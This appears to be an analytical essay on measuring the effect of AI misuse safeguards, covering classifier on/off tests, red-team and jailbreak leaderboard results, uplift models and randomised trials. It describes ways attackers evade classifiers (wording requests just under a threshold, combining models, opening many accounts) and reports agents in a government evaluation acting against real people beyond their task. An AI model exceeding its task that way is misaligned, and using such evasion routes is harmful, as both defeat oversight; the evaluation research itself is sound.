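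Even with a fixed rule, having so few models would be a problem. Suppose misuse rises by 2 cases for each point of capability, and the closest models on either side of the threshold are 10 points apart. With the same safeguards, the model above the threshold would have 20 more cases than the one below. If its stronger safeguards prevent 15, it still has 5 more, and the safeguards look harmful. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how misuse rises with capability on each side of the threshold. With only two models on a side, a straight line fits both exactly whatever the true relationship is, so the data can't show how wrong the line might be.

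The design is more promising within a single model, because there are far more requests than models. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50. Requests that score 49 and 51 are almost alike, but the model answers only those that score 49. With thousands of each, an analyst could measure whether a block makes users rephrase the request, leave, or go on to do something that gets them banned. Attackers who test the classifier could word their requests to score just below 50, and an unusually large number of requests at 48 and 49 would be a warning sign of this.

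The estimate would apply only to borderline requests, many of which are probably harmless if the developer keeps a wide safety margin. Blocking borderline requests may prevent very little harm, even if blocking requests that score 95 prevents a great deal.

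## Controlled tests and randomised safeguards

In a natural experiment, analysts have to wait for an accident to change the right thing for the right people. In a controlled experiment, researchers make the change themselves. They can send the same requests to one model with its safeguards on and then off, or toss a coin to decide which accounts get stricter filters. Neither the model's danger nor attackers' interest in it then influences who gets the stronger safeguards. In the notation of the first section, random assignment gives, on average:

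```
E[Y(0) | T=1] = E[Y(0) | T=0]
```

The error term in the raw comparison is therefore zero on average, so the plain difference between the groups estimates the safeguard effect. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow.

Laboratory tests give researchers more control but are somewhat less realistic, because researchers choose the requests and pay the testers to keep trying. Randomised experiments on real users avoid that problem, but they need a very large number of accounts when harm is rare, and they leave some people less protected.

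### The same requests with safeguards on and off

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an early test of this kind, in which a set of advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Both conditions used the same model and the same attempts, so the comparison needed no matching or adjustment. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, those first classifiers also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in the original test.

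In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a similar test of a simpler safeguard, the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before each conversation in the Claude app. The test requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the classifiers were off throughout. The system prompt reduced the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response from 5.33% to 0.47%, a cut of 91%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%. If users sent 10,000 harmful requests and a million sensitive but harmless ones, the system prompt would prevent about 490 harmful responses and cause about 3,400 needless refusals.

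The system prompt also changes how Fable 5.1 compares with Claude Opus 5. Without it, Fable 5.1 did worse (94.67% against 96.34%), and with it, Fable 5.1 did better (99.53% against 98.54%). The ranking of two models can therefore depend on which safeguards the tester left on.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic measured the model's abilities with all safeguards off. In one test, it wrote a full working exploit for flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic did not report separate results for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers fired consistently across these tests. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. On this evidence, the classifiers reduce the help an attacker gets from the level of Mythos 5.1 to that of Opus 4.8, but do not eliminate it. Unlike many real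 attacks, the capability tests also make their purpose explicit.

Anthropic also ran the classifiers on examples from each category of harmful cyber request, and the classifiers flagged essentially all of the examples. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 had, though more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. For a related test on finding software flaws, Anthropic used requests that its monitoring probes had flagged in real traffic. Probes are detectors that read a model's internal activity and need little compute. The test therefore excluded any request the probes missed. The first stage of Fable's cyber classifier is also a probe, so if it misses similar requests, the test makes the classifier look better than it is.

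A block rate also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of crude requests and 70% of well-disguised ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it blocks 84.5%. If nine in ten real attackers send crude requests, it blocks about 96%, and if they all disguise their requests well, it blocks 70%. Comparing results with the classifier on and off is sound for each type of request, but no laboratory test can show which types attackers will choose in future.

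### Testers who adapt

Human testers and automated attackers can change their approach after a block, which makes them more realistic than a fixed list of requests. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, it found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers reached a working exploit by also using a second, less capable model. A record that names only one model per case would omit one of the two models used in those sessions.

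Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even if the harmful questions were a random sample of what attackers ask, zero successes in 100 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which can call the model up to 400 times per task, found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. These attackers use all the attempts they are allowed, whereas a person might give up after ten refusals or switch to a rival's model. The tests would not count either outcome as a benefit of the safeguards.

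Results from adaptive testing can be less certain than they look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports 13 successful attacks in 695,000 attempts on an older classifier system and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest, a 73% lower rate. An attack was successful if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. But if the two systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 successful attacks would be on the newest.

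The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues, discussing a similar mismatch, argue that the classifier matters far more than the model it guards. They may be right, but testing both systems on the same model would avoid relying on that claim.

An attacker who gets past a classifier doesn't always get the model's full capability. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Counting every breach as a complete failure therefore understates the safeguards' effect.

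Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also runs tests with developers' cyber classifiers turned off to measure what the models can do. During one such evaluation in July 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its evaluations. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that AISI found safeguards had improved and varied between companies, but its testers could get past them in every system they tried.

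### The same attacks on four companies' models

Testers can also hold the attacks fixed and vary the model, which removes differences in attacker interest. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this in July 2026 and announced the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

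| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

Price, popularity and monitoring can't explain the gap between Fable and Grok here, as they could in a count of real misuse, because every model was tested with the same attacks. But all the attacks combined publicly documented techniques, so the zeros are weak evidence of how a skilled attacker with a new technique would fare. Skill mattered even with these known techniques, since random search made twice as many attempts as the experts but found only 63 of the 448 jailbreaks on Grok.

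FAR.AI's test also has no condition with safeguards off, so it measures how hard each model's safeguards are to bypass, not how much harm the model could do without them. A model that knows little and is easy to jailbreak may add less harm than a more knowledgeable, well-protected model whose safeguards occasionally fail. Because a model can look safe merely by being weak, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that developers publish results from both before and after they apply safeguards.

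### From testers' hours to expected harm

A developer still has to convert such results into an estimate of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example involves a hypothetical developer and novice attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

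The developer begins by measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. Testers try to get them answered, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). The results give a curve for each tester that relates time spent to requests fulfilled. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the delay a ban would have caused, because real bans would waste their time. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

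An "uplift model" turns this extra time into harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds:

```
risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt
uplift = risk with the protected assistant − risk with no assistant
```

The success curve p(t) differs between having no assistant, an unprotected one and a protected one. (The published formula for the risk with no assistant contains the unprotected curve, apparently a misprint.) If an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then:

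```
p_protected( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unprotected( r/Q )
```

The attacker makes the same progress as before, only later. Suppose an attacker makes one request a day and each takes two extra days to get through. Ninety days with the protected assistant are then worth 30 days with the unprotected one, and 30 days are worth 10. With invented success rates, including 0.3% after 10 days with the unprotected assistant, the chances are:

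| Time invested | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 90 days | 0.8% | 4% | 1% |

If there are 10 attempts a year, half of each length, the expected number of successes is 0.05 with no assistant, 0.25 with the unprotected assistant and 0.065 with the protected one. The safeguards cut the assistant's uplift from 0.2 successes a year to 0.015. Multiplying these figures by *D* would give the expected damage.

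These numbers hold only while the extra time stays at two days per request. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on everything, E(r) drops almost to zero and the protected assistant is barely better protected than the unprotected one. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* notes that more people look for ways past the safeguards after release, so the developer has to keep testing. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, with illustrative inputs, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after such a jailbreak appears. They give their hypothetical developer one month to respond, which would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days.

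Field data could replace or check several of the inputs:

| Input | Where Clymer and colleagues get it | What field data could add |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Expert judgement | Detected attempts, corrected for missed ones |
| Time attackers will invest | Expert judgement | How long real attackers keep trying after a block |
| Time to get past safeguards | Paid testers | Time from an attacker's first block to first useful answer, and from a ban to a new account |
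| Requests a day | Experts, using capability tests | Logs of disrupted operations |
| Chance of success | Experts, using capability tests | Very little for catastrophic harms |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement | Records of past attacks, where there are any |

The number of attempts matters most for comparing tiers. The model uses the same number whether or not the assistant has safeguards, so it leaves out people the safeguards deter from trying. The baseline is also hard to define. If attackers can unlock a rival's AI model for $58, their chances without this assistant may be much better than with no assistant at all, in which case the safeguards prevent less harm overall.

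Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they handle the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values. That is reasonable for release decisions, but it biases measurements of the safeguards' effect, because testers who are more skilled than the average novice make the safeguards look less effective against novices than they are. An analyst who wants to know how much harm a tier prevents needs a best estimate as well as a cautious one.

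### A laboratory trial of AI help

Researchers can estimate the chance of success by giving volunteers a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing people working without AI, the AI working alone, and people working with it. They argue that these trials should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In their view, most earlier studies were too small or lacked a proper control group.

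In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of AI models from mid-2025 with 153 laboratory novices. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four and five people. Their ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore evidence against a fivefold improvement but doesn't rule out a doubling. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group.

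The trial compared people who had AI help with people who did not, so it is evidence about access to AI. It didn't compare stronger safeguards with weaker ones, so it can't show whether a higher tier works. A trial of safeguards would give one group a model with safeguards, a second group the same model without them, and a third group no AI. The result also predates current models by more than a year. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

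### Randomising safeguards among real users

Real attackers choose their own targets and decide when to give up, so the most direct test of a safeguard would randomise it among real accounts. Suppose a classifier blocks requests with danger scores above 50 for a random half of accounts and above 40 for the other half. Both halves use the same model in the same weeks and, on average, include equally many attackers of equal skill, so any difference in harm beyond chance comes from the threshold.

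The trial estimates the effect of moving the threshold from 50 to 40, a much smaller change than moving the model to another tier. Some parts of a tier, such as security against theft, can't vary by account because they protect one set of model weights for everyone.

To avoid detection bias, the trial also needs a separate detector that runs on all accounts, and reviewers who don't know which half a case came from.

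The obvious ethical objection to randomising safeguards is that one group is less protected than it could be. Patients in a medical trial can consent to the risk, but the people at risk here include a fraudster's future victims, whom nobody can ask. This objection seems decisive to me against switching off biological weapons classifiers for a random group, however much we would learn from the trial. It is much weaker when the control group keeps the current threshold and the other group gets a stricter one, since nobody loses protection. The burden then falls on legitimate users whom the stricter filter blocks by mistake.

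Trials that loosen a safeguard can also be defensible if the developer intends to loosen it anyway. When Anthropic relaxed Fable's biology classifier in August 2026, its announcement described a change for the model as a whole. Relaxing a filter for a tenth of accounts first would expose fewer people to a mistake and provide a comparison group. The developer would need an independent committee with the power to stop the trial and a rule set in advance for when to stop it.

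### Attackers with many accounts

Random assignment works only if people stay in their assigned group, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. If each account has a 50% chance of weaker safeguards, someone with five accounts has a 97% chance of getting at least one weakly protected account. Suppose 100 attackers do this, and that 80 would succeed if everyone had weak safeguards and 40 if everyone had strong ones. In the trial, nearly all of them find a weakly protected account and use it, so the weakly protected group has close to 80 cases and the other has almost none. The strong safeguards then appear to prevent nearly all misuse, when giving them to everyone would only halve it.

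Spillover can also hide part of the effect. If attackers use the weakly protected accounts to develop a jailbreak that works against both groups' safeguards, harm rises in the strongly protected group too.

The usual remedy is to assign whole clusters of accounts that probably belong together, such as those with the same payment card, organisation or network. Accounts in one cluster resemble each other, so each adds less information. Statisticians multiply the required sample by a design effect:

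```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Here m is the number of accounts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between accounts in the same cluster. With 100 accounts per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.99, so the trial needs about twice as many accounts.

### Random order and record-only classifiers

A developer that has already decided to strengthen a safeguard can introduce the change to groups of users in random order. Every group eventually gets the stronger safeguard, and randomising the order removes the confounding that affects ordinary staggered releases. If engineers need several weeks to update every platform anyway, randomising may not delay anyone's protection much.

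Randomising the order in which platforms get a safeguard is a weak test when there are few platforms. If three of six platforms get it first, there are only 20 ways to choose them, so those three would have the three largest falls in misuse one time in 20 even if the safeguard had no effect. Randomly assigning thousands of clusters of accounts gives a much more precise answer than assigning a handful of platforms.

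Developers can also run a new classifier in a shadow deployment, where it records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues tested their newest system this way on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage for another check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, 87% fewer than the 0.38% in the first published test of the original classifiers. The drop would be about 32% if measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the previous-generation system they tested. Some of the flagged requests may also have been harmful, so 0.05% is better read as the share of all requests that the system would have blocked.

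A shadow deployment, in which the new classifier records its decisions without acting on them, was a sensible way to check how often the new system would interrupt people, and it involved no random assignment. It can't measure the classifier's effect on attackers, because they never encounter it and have no reason to change their behaviour. Ordinary logs don't show whether a blocked request would have succeeded, but a shadow deployment can, because the model answers the request and reviewers can see how useful the answer was. A developer could learn the same thing without helping an attacker by blocking the request and generating the answer privately, but it would not see what the attacker would have asked next.

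### How many accounts a trial needs

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 accounts successfully misuse a model, and a stricter safeguard would cut this to 5. The standard formula for the number of accounts in each group is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two misuse rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. Each group needs about 470,000 accounts, which a large developer has.

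| Cases before and after | Accounts per group |
|---|---|
| 10 and 5 per 100,000 | 470,000 |
| 10 and 8 per 100,000 | 3.5 million |
| 10 and 5 per 100,000, but the developer finds only a fifth of them | 2.4 million |
| 1 and 0.5 per 100 million | 4.7 billion |

Two groups of 4.7 billion accounts each would require more accounts than there are people. To detect a halving at any of these rates, the trial would have to record about 70 cases in total. No ethical trial of protections against mass-casualty weapons could wait for 70 successes.

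For fraud or ordinary malware, 70 cases is a realistic number. For rarer harms, a trial could measure an earlier step, such as the share of people trying to misuse the model who get a useful answer. If a stricter safeguard would cut that share from 20% to 10%, about 200 such people per group would be enough, as long as the developer identifies them in the same way in both groups. Estimating how much harm those answers would have caused then requires something like the uplift model, whose inputs would still come mostly from expert judgement.
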